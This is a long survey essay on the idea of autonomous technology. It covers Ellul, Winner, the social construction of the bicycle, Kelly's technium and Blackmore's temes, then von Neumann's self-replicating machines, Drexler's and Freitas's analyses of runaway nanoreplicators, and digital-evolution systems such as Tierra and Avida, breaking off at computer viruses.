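The thesis of autonomous technology holds that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people intend. This can mean little more than that no single person or government controls the direction of technology as a whole, just as nobody planned the end of the Courtois cornet. It can also mean that technology pursues its own reproduction, like a tapeworm, whose body and life cycle serve to make more tapeworms at its host's expense. The second claim is very different from the first, since no single person controls the English language either, and English does not pursue anything.

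The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the best-known argument for autonomy in 1954. His subject is "technique", by which he means every rational method of getting results efficiently, so that advertising and office management count as well as engines. Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, argues that technique is self-augmenting, for four reasons:

1. Technical progress does not go backwards unless a whole society collapses. Individual techniques meet barriers, but the total can always grow, just as one can always add 1 to a number.
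2. Each discovery follows almost necessarily from earlier ones. Human intervention is only an "incidental cause", because anyone with up-to-date knowledge could make the next discovery.
3. Techniques combine, so that progress in one field causes progress in several others. Propaganda, for example, came from combining communications, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government.
4. Techniques use up wood, coal, oil and even water, so people have to keep inventing to make good the loss.

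There is good evidence for the second reason. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If either man had never worked on the telephone, the world would still have had it. Ellul is right that individual inventors are usually replaceable, but that doesn't mean technology could do without inventors altogether, or without investors and customers.

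Ellul's own history also weakens his claim. He attributes the technical growth of the eighteenth century to five conditions, including a growing population, a suitable economy and a society loose enough to change. He grants that Germans and Russians may have made great inventions in the same period, but says their societies did not apply them, and "only application counts". If so, the previous state of technique did not determine what came next. Ellul replies in effect that things have changed, since he claims only that technique is the deciding factor "today". He would then need to show when and why social conditions stopped mattering.

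The third reason anticipates Arthur by half a century. For example, suppose one in every thousand pairs of techniques yields something useful. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, which would probably yield nothing useful, while a thousand techniques make 499,500 pairs, which would yield about 500 inventions. If any number of techniques can combine, each new one roughly doubles the possible combinations, which is the geometric progression Ellul claims.

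In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl and colleagues (2023) built a similar calculation into an equation that produces a very long period of slow growth followed by a steep rise, much like the economic record before and after the Industrial Revolution. Critics object that the curve has this shape only when the equation's constants are given unrealistic values, and that the equation cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution started in England. Even if the equation is correct, it describes only the speed of growth, and somebody still has to try the combinations and decide which results are worth keeping.

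These reasons support the claim that nobody controls technology as a whole. *In and Out of Control* describes Ellul's theory as naturalistic, meaning that it attributes the displacement of other values to conditions in modern societies and not to a hidden force. In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul went much further and called technology a kind of organism and an end in itself. His fourth reason comes closest to supporting this, since it describes a need that grows as technique grows. But people are the ones who have this need, because they must invent a substitute for coal if they want to stay warm.

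### Winner's reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner starts *Autonomous Technology* (1977) from a contradiction in how scholars write about industrialization. They describe a process that nobody can stop, but they also describe inventors, firms and governments making free choices, often in the same book. Winner thinks grammar is partly to blame, because the noun "industrialization" sounds like something that runs by itself, as ionization does, while the verb "industrialize" needs someone to do it.

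Winner is dismissive of supposed laws of history. The historian Henry Adams calculated that the useful power people got from coal doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900, a 64-fold increase, and announced a "law of acceleration". Winner answers that Adams would have done better to cite America's growing population, the increase in industrial cities and the shrinking frontier.

Winner also sets out the opposing view, that behind industrialization there are always industrialists. His example is nineteenth-century China, where people actively opposed modern technology. In cases like this, he writes, development could begin only after a colonial power or an upheaval at home had overcome the resistance. The example supports both views, because it shows that a society can refuse a technology but may suffer badly if its rivals have accepted it. Such competition can leave nobody in control, even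 if machines have no goals of their own.

Winner's own idea is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. Suppose an electricity company builds a large power station to meet demand. The station is expensive and pays for itself only if it runs near full capacity, so the company advertises electric heating. It also lobbies the officials who set its prices and warns of shortages when it wants to expand. After some years, people inside and outside the company judge its success by how much electricity it sells, although the original aim was to keep houses lit and warm.

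This argument comes closer than the earlier ones to showing that technology pursues its own reproduction, because it describes growth that no longer depends on the purpose behind it. But the company, rather than the technology, pursues this growth, through managers and shareholders who profit from it. A university with too many lecture halls may behave similarly. The company is also not tied to electricity and would sell gas if that were more profitable. Governments can break up companies or take them over, though this becomes harder once a company has influence over its regulators.

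### Who chose the bicycle?

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged the idea that technology has its own logic in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard bicycle had a very high front wheel, which carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals but threw him over the handlebars if he hit a stone. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous. Women and older men thought it unsafe, and a woman in long skirts could hardly ride it.

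Since these groups saw different problems, makers offered them different solutions, including tricycles, altered high-wheelers and bicycles with two low wheels. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tire in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and found the fat tires funny. Once riders who used the tires began to win races, racers saw them as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker estimate that the modern bicycle design took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898.

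They describe this as alternating variation and selection, so they accept calling it evolution. But they reject the assumption that the best design wins on its own merits, because the groups disagreed about what a good bicycle was. This is a serious problem for Ellul's second reason, because all the makers of 1879 worked from the same earlier techniques, which allowed several different bicycles.

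Ellul's defenders can point out that the disagreement ended with people almost everywhere riding roughly the same machine. Once makers had good chains and air tires, the high wheel lost its main advantage, so the techniques did narrow the choice in the end. Winner objected in 1993 that the method covers only the groups that had a say. A weaver could not refuse the loom his employer had installed the way a cyclist could refuse to buy a high-wheeler.

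The history of the bicycle is therefore evidence against the claim that technology pursues its own reproduction, since every step depended on what somebody wanted. It is compatible with the claim that no single person was in control, because no group of riders or makers decided the outcome alone.

### The technium and the third replicator

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, used the word "technium" in *What Technology Wants* (2010) for the whole connected system of technology, including software, laws and institutions. He argues that the technium has wants in the sense in which a plant wants light. It has no awareness, but it tends towards greater complexity and diversity, among other things. (Peter Haff later made the stronger claim that people are themselves parts of such a system.)

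Kelly relies heavily on simultaneous inventions like the telephone and on the survival of old technologies. He suggested to Eldredge that human designs never truly go extinct. Eldredge agrees that extinction is rare, because people can rebuild a lost design from a drawing or a surviving example, but he offers as real extinctions the failed American cornets, which nobody had made again as of 2004.

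Technology can tend in a direction without pursuing a goal or reproducing, just as rivers tend towards the sea. Kelly admits that people reproduce technology and calls humans its reproductive organs, which is close to Butler's picture of machines that breed with help. Kelly's evidence supports the claim that no single person controls technology, and the "wants" are a metaphor for the trends he sees in it.

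The British psychologist Susan Blackmore makes the stronger claim in earnest. She builds on Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture such as a tune or a habit that people copy from one another. She argues that genes were the first replicator on Earth and memes the second. The third is digital information that machines copy, which she named "temes" in 2008. For this information to be a new replicator, machines must copy it, produce variants of it and select among them, all without people. Blackmore expects such information to spread because it is good at spreading, and the computers that hold it to use ever more energy and materials, even if this harms people and the planet. Unlike most of these writers, she names resources that people and technology might both need.

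Eldredge rejects this way of thinking about culture, arguing that pieces of information cannot compete because "information doesn't give a damn whether it exists at all". Genes don't care either, as he accepts, but selection still changes how common they are. Blackmore's argument requires variants that spread without people choosing them, but those variants don't need desires.

Gabora's *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) contains a better objection. She accepts that groups with superior weapons have eliminated other groups, but denies that this is selection in the strict sense, which requires competition among sets of instructions for structures that copy themselves. The objection works well for cornets, because somebody has to build a cornet from the drawing, and Eldredge himself remarks that it takes people to replicate the information. It works less well for computer files,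 which computers copy exactly and in huge numbers, usually without supervision, so Blackmore has a good case that machines now do the copying.

Blackmore's case is weaker for selection. A search engine's rankings affect which pages people find, and so which ones they copy and imitate, without an employee judging each page. But its owners adjust it according to what users click on and what advertisers pay for, so users are choosing collectively, as buyers of kettles do. Blackmore gives a plausible account of how information could come to promote its own reproduction, in the sense that genes do, but she has not shown that people play no part in selection. Even if machines did all the choosing, the files would still depend on people for disks and electricity.

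## Machines that copy themselves, and the threat to the biosphere

In the late 1940s the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build its own successor, including the hardware. Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on this period, that he wanted extremely complex machines that could solve scientific and engineering problems. Living things had become more complex by reproducing over many generations, so he asked whether machines could do the same.

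### A machine and its description

Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract when they receive a signal. The machine consists of three units and carries a description:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever a description specifies, using parts from its surroundings.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it.
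- The controller, C, starts the other two units in the right order.
- The description is a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building A, B and C.

Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. C starts the copier, which uses up the description and makes three copies of it.
2. C starts the constructor, which follows one copy as instructions, uses it up, and builds a new A, B and C.
3. C attaches the second copy to the new machine and releases it. The parent keeps the third.

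(In von Neumann's own version the copier made only two copies, which left the parent with none.)

Von Neumann's design uses the machine's description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Cells turned out to do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

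The double use also explains why some errors are hereditary. Suppose the machine has an extra device, such as a drill, which is included in the description. If the drill bit snaps, the offspring still gets a good one, because the constructor works from the description, not from the parent's drill. But if the description of the drill changes, the copier duplicates the change, the constructor builds it, and all later generations have the altered drill. Von Neumann expected most random changes to be fatal, since an error in the description of A, B or C would usually leave the offspring sterile. A change to the drill could persist, and if it affected how many copies the machine left, all of Lewontin's conditions would hold.

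### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann noticed that ordinary machines make things simpler than themselves, as when a lathe makes bolts, but that animals and plants descend from much simpler ancestors. He concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler machines, while those with more can make machines at least as complicated as themselves. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

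The reasoning is that a lathe can make only a few kinds of object, while a general constructor can build anything a description specifies, including a machine with more devices than the constructor has. The extra complexity comes from changes in the description. But the threshold remains a conjecture, and von Neumann admitted he didn't know how to measure complexity.

Much simpler objects can copy themselves. In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose showed this with two kinds of wooden block, A and B, in a narrow channel. Loose blocks alone never linked when he shook the channel, but if he first added a linked pair with A on the left, the loose blocks that bumped into it formed more pairs with A on the left. A pair with B on the left likewise produced more pairs of its own kind. Penrose's pairs have heredity, but with only two variants, evolution cannot produce anything new. *Von Neumann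 and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, accordingly treats the threshold as a condition for evolving by natural selection, not for copying alone.

Von Neumann left out fuel, repair and the origin of the parts, and he conceded that these might be the more important half of the problem. Before he died in 1957, he finished a detailed design only for an abstract version on a grid of squares. One machine and its description needed about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995. According to Sipper, physical self-copying proved so difficult that most researchers have kept to such grids, where they don't have to deal with energy or construction.

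### Plants on the seashore, a factory on the Moon

The American mathematician Edward Moore (1956) proposed an "artificial living plant" that would take materials from air, water and soil, get its energy from sunlight, make its own parts and assemble them into a copy of itself. People would harvest these plants for a material the plants had extracted. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe this as the first known suggestion for putting self-replicating machines to practical use.

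Moore thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well. He expected the chemistry to be the hardest part. He would count the project a success if the plants doubled in number faster than money doubles at compound interest. At 5 percent, for example, money doubles in about fourteen years, so a plant that took twenty years to copy itself would fail this test.

Moore suggested starting the artificial plants on the seashore and perhaps moving on to deserts, Antarctica and the surface of the ocean. The location greatly affects how much they would compete with nature. A machine in a bare desert takes light that almost nothing else was using, but one that floats on the sea shades the plankton on which most marine animals ultimately depend. Moore gave ecological problems one sentence. He was more careful about evolution, and advised against giving an artificial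 plant the ability to evolve "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Uncontrolled selection would favor plants that escape the harvesters, who need them to be easy to catch.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara proposed a self-replicating factory on the Moon, which has no biosphere. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, devotes a chapter to the plan. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land, mine the lunar soil and build a second factory in about a year. If nothing ran short, one seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years.

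The difficulty is making every part on site, which engineers call closure. A factory that needs ball bearings must have a machine that grinds them, and the grinding machine has its own bearings, motor and electronics, which other machines must make. Each machine added to make a missing part may need further parts that the factory can't yet make. In 1957 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse asked what the simplest workshop was that could make all its own parts, and nobody has answered the question.

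The NASA group thought that perhaps 90 to 96 percent closure by mass was realistic, with light but difficult items such as microelectronics coming from Earth. Each new factory would then need 4 to 10 tonnes of imports, or roughly 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes for the 1,023 factories built in those ten years. Whoever made the chips could stop the growth by withholding them, much as the people in Čapek's play could threaten the robots with the loss of the formula.

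### Ten hours of doubling

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described replicators too small to see, which would build things molecule by molecule. He imagined a single replicator in a bottle of chemicals, taking 1,000 seconds to copy itself. If every copy did the same, the number would double every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. Some scientists, including the chemist Richard Smalley, doubted that such machines were possible.

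The result is less alarming than it looks because the replicators are so light. Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA volume, later quantified Drexler's warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would weigh about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. At that weight, 69 billion of them would weigh about a tenth of a milligram, roughly as much as a grain of sand.

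On the same figures, the population weighs a tonne after 69 doublings, or about 19 hours. After 109 doublings, or 30 hours, it weighs as much as all the carbon in all living things, with half of that mass added in the last 17 minutes.

Drexler himself pointed out that the replicators would use up the chemicals in their bottle long before they outweighed a planet. Even with plenty of food, growth would slow in a solid lump of replicators, because only those on the outside can reach it. The lump's radius therefore grows at a steady speed, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

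The best check on Drexler's example is bacteria, the fastest of which double in 900 to 1,200 seconds, about as quickly as his replicator. They have not taken over the world because they run out of food, get too hot or too cold, and get eaten by other organisms. As in the competition equations, a high growth rate alone does not determine which population ends up with the resources. Drexler's warning therefore depends on the other advantages he gives his replicators.

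### Better plants and tougher bacteria

Drexler gave two versions of the threat. In the first, artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells crowd out real plants. In the second, tough "bacteria" that can eat anything spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Drexler wrote that such replicators might be "superior in an evolutionary sense, but this need not make them valuable."

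The "plants" would truly compete with living plants, since both need light. A solar cell converts perhaps ten or twenty times as much of the light that falls on it as a typical crop does. But Freitas's figures imply that growing a kilogram of living matter takes about 9 megajoules of energy, while building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would take about 100. The two differences roughly cancel, so it isn't clear that artificial leaves would grow faster, weight for weight. Their real advantage may be that nothing can eat them. Imported weeds often spread for the same reason, because the insects that eat them were left behind.

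The "bacteria" are closer to predators, because they use living things as both building material and fuel. An ordinary predator that eats all its prey starves, and these machines would likewise shut down when they ran out of food, but that would not restore the forest they had consumed.

Neither version requires the machines to evolve. A fixed design that copied itself perfectly would do just as much damage if it could survive outdoors without human help. Drexler's warning is about autonomous reproduction, and natural selection would matter only later, if the copies began to differ.

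### What Freitas calculated

Freitas called the destruction of the biosphere by replicators "ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment. He assumed the machines were made mostly of carbon and took 100 seconds as a reasonable minimum copying time. If growth had no other limits, the replicators would consume all living things in about two hours. He then examined the other limits on their growth.

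Replicators drifting on the wind at about 10 meters a second would take roughly a month to reach the far side of the Earth from one starting point. Freitas did not think this limit was reliable, because replicators that started from many places would have less far to travel.

Living matter contains plenty of carbon, but the machine designs of the time also needed sulfur, which is scarce. Collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, so a copy that would have taken 100 seconds could take more than an hour. Choosing better materials might avoid most of the delay.

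Ordinary rock has almost no usable energy, so replicators could not power themselves by consuming it. Living matter has much more, but possibly not enough. A kilogram of it contains enough carbon for at most 0.23 kilograms of machine. Building that much machine would take 23 megajoules, but burning a kilogram of wood yields only about 19. Burning also turns the carbon needed for building into gas. Freitas concluded that replicators might be unable to convert the whole biosphere into machines on chemical energy alone, though the biosphere would be dead by the time they ran out.

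Freitas considered waste heat the most important limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building a kilogram of replicator gives off as much heat as burning about five kilograms of wood. The faster the population grows, the hotter the Earth gets. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas thought people would notice at once, the replicators' last doubling has to take at least about 20 months. If they heat the planet to the boiling point of water, at which their food starts to cook, the last doubling can take as little as 12 days.

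The 20-month figure may be too long. Freitas's table assigns 100 megajoules to every kilogram of living matter, although by his own account less than a quarter of that matter could become machines. If we count only the machines made in the last doubling, the same 4°C of warming allows them to finish in about ten weeks.

His claim that their heat would make fast replicators easy to detect also overlooks how little time detection could leave for a response. Satellites might first detect them when their heat output equaled all human power use, about 10¹³ watts. At 100 seconds per copy, they would then need only about 12 more doublings, or some 20 minutes, to give off enough heat to raise the Earth's temperature by 19°C. At Drexler's 1,000 seconds, this would take about three and a half hours. The heat would then force them to slow down, and Freitas calculated that the remaining 17 doublings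 would take about seven months. Defenders would therefore need to have their equipment ready before the replicators were detected.

Freitas's own example of "gray dust," airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, has the same problem. The replicators would stop growing exponentially once they blocked out the Sun, because they would be shading one another. He estimates that they would cover the sky only three and a half hours after they had dimmed sunlight by a detectable 1 percent.

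Slow replicators could avoid making detectable heat, but they would have to consume living matter faster than forests and plankton grow back. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter every year. The range is wide because nobody knows how strongly plants would respond. Such replicators would also take years, during which people could find them by sampling soil and water.

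The calculations make the two-hour catastrophe very unlikely but do not show that a slower one is impossible. They also depend heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replied that no known design came close to 0.1.

### Who would build one?

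Freitas thought a replicator able to eat the biosphere was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because building one would take a long, deliberate effort. If he is right, the main danger is that someone will build one on purpose, and the risk depends partly on how much reason anyone has to do so.

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicator. Tiny machines fixed inside a factory could make products, including parts for another factory, while people supplied purified chemicals and power. These machines would have no way to move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. A free-living replicator would also need equipment for foraging, which would make it harder to design and worse at manufacturing. Phoenix and Drexler therefore recommended banning anything that resembled one, and thought that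 new weapons from the same technology were a more pressing worry.

The argument is persuasive about industry, because a manufacturer has no use for a machine that escapes, just as a dairy farmer has no use for a cow that can live in the woods. It is weaker as a guarantee of safety, because someone who wants to do harm has different incentives. It also assumes that customers are willing to supply the chemicals and power, whereas Moore's plants were attractive because they would find their own.

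Freitas and Merkle also recommend a precaution called the broadcast architecture, in which replicators store no complete description of themselves and receive each instruction from a central computer. People would again control the instructions for copying, and the machines would stop copying themselves if the signal stopped. In von Neumann's terms, this design removes the part that makes errors hereditary, so the machines cannot evolve either.

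Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that society give up the most dangerous new technologies, including nanotechnology. ETC, a watchdog group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety was settled. Freitas asked for a moratorium only on machines that forage and reproduce by themselves. He also called for satellites to watch for hot spots and for research into defenses.

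In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that a broad ban would make the world more dangerous, because it would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible people working on defenses. Their argument depends on the assumption that secret research is very hard to detect. Joy objected that a shield of defensive machines would be too dangerous to deploy. His concern was reasonable, because a shield covering the planet would need the same kind of technology as the threat, though Freitas preferred defenders that could not copy themselves.

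### How close machines come today

People have built several machines that assemble copies of themselves, nearly all from parts that are already very capable. In 1958 the American chemist Homer Jacobson built one with a model railway. A pair of cars on a siding detected suitable cars as they went by and switched them onto another siding, where they formed a second pair. But the cars already contained the necessary instructions, so the first pair did not pass any on.

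Von Neumann had warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away. The warning applies to more recent work too. In 2005 a team at Cornell University showed a stack of four robotic cubes that built another stack in a few minutes, but every cube came with its own motor and electronics, and people put the spare cubes within reach. The RepRap, a 3D printer first shown copying itself in 2008, prints many of the plastic parts for another printer, but people buy the motors, metal rods and circuit boards and put everything together. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) reviewed such attempts and found that none of the technologies could reproduce complex functional elements.

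In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported clumps of frog cells that pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new clumps that did the same. The researchers supplied the loose cells, and the process stopped after a few generations. The clumps were also made of living cells, which had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems.

No publicly known machine makes all its own parts from raw materials and assembles them without people. Automated factories can make robots, but the robots' chips come from plants that need ultrapure chemicals, lenses and spare parts from hundreds of other firms. The smallest system that can now make all its own parts is probably a large share of the world's industry, and it employs people at almost every stage.

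## Programs that evolved inside computers

Building a copy is the hard part for a physical machine, but a computer can copy a program in a fraction of a second. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used this speed on the computer that von Neumann's team had built at Princeton. He filled a row of 512 places with small whole numbers. At each step, a number copied itself to places that depended on its own value and on the numbers already there. A number could move along the row alone, but it needed others nearby to make more copies of itself. When two different numbers landed on the same place, another rule could put a new number there, which served as a mutation.

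Groups of numbers that reproduced as a unit soon appeared. Parasites also appeared, which multiplied only with the help of another group and often destroyed it. But in many runs, one kind of group eventually filled the row, and nothing new appeared after that.

Later researchers tried to evolve working programs. In Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in 1984, programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. Farmer and Belin (1990) report in *Artificial Life* that the physicist Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues let such programs mutate, and that simple copying programs arose from a partly random start. But any program could write over any other, so when an experiment began with a working self-copier, its descendants soon filled one another with stray code until none could reproduce.

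### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an American ecologist who had spent years studying vines in the rain forests of Costa Rica, got around this by writing a virtual computer, a computer that exists only as a program running on a real one. He named it Tierra. Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that several scientists at Los Alamos expected him to get nothing but junk, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always produces a program that doesn't work.

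Ray therefore designed a more forgiving machine language. It has only 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. An ordinary jump instruction gives the exact address of the code to run next, so one extra instruction in the wrong place can spoil it. A jump in Tierra gives a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead, and the computer looks for the nearest matching pattern. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, sets out the rest of the system:

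- Memory. There is room for 60,000 instructions. A program can read and run code anywhere, but it can write only in its own block and in one that it has requested for its offspring.
- The ancestor. Ray wrote a single program of 80 instructions. It finds the marks at its beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, requests a block of that size, copies itself into it and releases the copy with a processor of its own.
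- Mutation. Tierra flips bits at random, mostly during copying. At Ray's usual rates, somewhere between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error.
- Death. When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper frees the space of the program at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and most errors move a program one place forward, so faulty programs tend to die sooner.

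Engineers who design with evolution normally score every design and have the software copy the best ones. Tierra does not score its programs, and a program leaves descendants if it copies itself before it reaches the head of the queue, so the selection is uncontrolled.

Ray did choose the conditions, however, and they strongly affected which programs did well. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying sooner. If time is proportional to length, that advantage disappears, and Ray could also change the rule to favour long programs. Once he had set the conditions, he left the programs to evolve on their own.

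### What evolved

Ray first let the ancestor run freely on the night of 3 January 1990. He had expected to spend years improving it. Instead, shorter programs appeared that could not copy themselves and multiplied anyway. The fullest sequence that he describes went as follows:

1. Parasites of 45 instructions. The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110, so a single flipped bit can turn the first mark into the second. The mutant then measures itself only as far as the copying routine, and its offspring lack the routine altogether. But when such an offspring calls for the pattern 1100, the computer finds it in a neighbor, and the parasite runs the neighbor's routine.
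2. Resistant hosts of 79 instructions. Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, and the parasite's line soon died out.
3. Parasites of 51 instructions. Ray tested 15 variants of this length against a resistant host, and one of them could invade.
4. Hosts of 80 instructions that exploit parasites. They differ from the ancestor in 19 places. When a parasite runs their copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the host. These hosts drove the parasites extinct.
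5. Programs of 61 instructions that can reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each one relies on a mark in its neighbor.
6. Programs of 27 instructions that sit between two of these neighbors, intercept control as it passes, and get themselves copied.

Ray (1992) says the whole sequence took a billion instructions. His larger computers ran about a million instructions a minute, so the sequence would take them about 17 hours. Not every run followed this sequence. Resistant hosts, for example, appeared only in some runs.

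Programs also became better at copying themselves. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) reports that when Ray favored short programs, self-copying programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 in a little over 1,500 generations. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to make its first copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In another run, a program evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, which reduced the time spent managing the loop. Human programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling.

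Words like "parasite" can make a list of instructions sound more alive than it is. The literary scholar Hayles writes that the program operates "as much within the imagination as it does within the computer". This is a fair warning about Ray's livelier passages, which describe creatures as trusting and then betrayed. But the vocabulary doesn't affect the population counts, in which a 45-instruction program disappears without a host nearby.

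The parasite also harms its host less than one might expect from its name. It runs the host's copying routine on its own processor time, so it doesn't slow the host, and the two compete only for memory. If hosts become rare, most parasites can't find a copying routine, and they die off until the hosts recover. This dependence protects the hosts from extinction but doesn't stop their numbers from falling.

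In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and ran programs of 20 different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained, much as competitive exclusion would predict. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. This single comparison suggests that even in a very simple world, knowing which competitor copies fastest may not be enough to predict which ones survive.

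### Avida

Tierra's programs had no task other than reproducing. In the 1990s Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown built a similar system called Avida, in which programs can get extra processor time by doing calculations. In the standard version of Avida, each program also has its own memory, so programs can't run one another's code.

Richard Lenski, a biologist known for his long-running experiment with bacteria, worked with Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock, using Avida to study how complex abilities arise. Their paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, appeared in *Nature* in 2003. The hardest task was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and puts a 1 wherever they agree. The programs had only one built-in logical operation, and to perform EQU they had to use it at least five times in the right arrangement.

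Lenski and his colleagues started 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, all from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. They rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. EQU, the hardest, evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, it evolved in none. Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared but became useful in combination with later ones. A few years later, Arthur and Polak found that complex logic circuits also needed simpler ones to evolve first.

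The experiment is strong evidence that mutation and selection can build a complicated function that nobody wrote. It is weaker evidence about uncontrolled selection, because the experimenters decided what to reward and by how much. Although they never picked individual programs, this control made them more like breeders than Ray was.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2020) includes an anecdote from Ofria that shows how selection can defeat the person controlling it. Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its ancestor. This worked for a while, but then reproduction began to speed up again.

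The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the surviving programs reproduced slowly when they received those numbers and quickly otherwise. Ofria changed the test's inputs to match those of the main environment. Programs then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations at random, only some of the time. A program that performs them half the time has an even chance of passing the test and can still reproduce faster afterwards.

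Ofria removed every fast variant he could detect, so the only fast variants left were those his test missed. The programs did not intend to fool him and had no representation of him. This story is a researcher's recollection, not a controlled experiment, but the same reasoning applies to any heritable trait that someone screens for imperfectly.

### Whether the novelty runs out

Tierra is valuable to biologists because it meets Lewontin's conditions in a computer's memory. The biologist John Maynard Smith observed in 1992 that we had been able to study only one evolving system and couldn't wait for space travel to provide a second (quoted in Winfield, 2024, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*). Parasitism seems to evolve easily in such systems, since it appeared in both Barricelli's numbers and Tierra, but it requires a world in which one replicator can make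 use of another.

Ray defined a living system as one that copies itself and can undergo open-ended evolution, which keeps producing structures and processes that nobody designed. He claimed that Tierra could evolve this way and compared his goal to the Cambrian explosion, when many of the main animal groups appeared within a geologically short time.

Ray's own results give reason for doubt. In *Evolutionary Optimization*, Ray (1995) reports that in every run favoring short programs, the programs eventually stopped shrinking, however long the run continued. Some minimum length is unavoidable because a program needs instructions to copy itself, but some runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions although a 22-instruction program was possible. Presumably, reaching 22 would have required changes that first made the programs worse.

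When Ray's rule favored neither short nor long programs, programs stayed around 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and remained there. One run that favored long programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, but a longer program does not necessarily do anything new. An entry on Tierra published by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, concludes that the claim of open-endedness has not been borne out, and that Tierra, like other digital systems, eventually stops producing anything new.

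By 1994 Ray was planning a larger world for digital organisms, a "reserve" that would run on the spare processor time of thousands of networked computers. He and his colleagues ran a version of it later in the decade, but it did not produce the evolutionary explosion they had hoped for.

There is no generally accepted explanation. One likely reason is that Tierra offers little to adapt to. Its memory is the same everywhere, and once programs copy efficiently and exploit their neighbors, they have few other ways to survive and reproduce. Avida's list of tasks is longer but also finite. On Earth, by contrast, a new kind of organism often creates opportunities for others, as trees do for climbing plants. Population size may also matter. Tierra typically held a few hundred programs at a time, vastly fewer than the number of bacteria in a spoonful of soil.

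These programs also depended on people for almost everything. Ray wrote the ancestor, designed a language in which errors do little damage, and protected each program's memory from the others. People paid for the electricity. The programs competed only with one another for processor time and memory, and anyone could stop them all by closing the simulation.

One of those contributions, the hand-written ancestor, has since turned out to be unnecessary in some cases. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the halves again. The language allowed a program to copy bytes from one half to the other. In about 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs arose and took over within 16,000 rounds, and they could arise even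 with random mutation switched off. The choice of language still matters, because self-copying programs did not arise by themselves in another language the team tried, though a person could write one.

### Computer viruses

Ray kept his programs on a virtual computer partly because he feared that evolving machine code might escape and be very hard to eradicate. On the real computer they were only data, like the text in a word processor, so they could not run by themselves.

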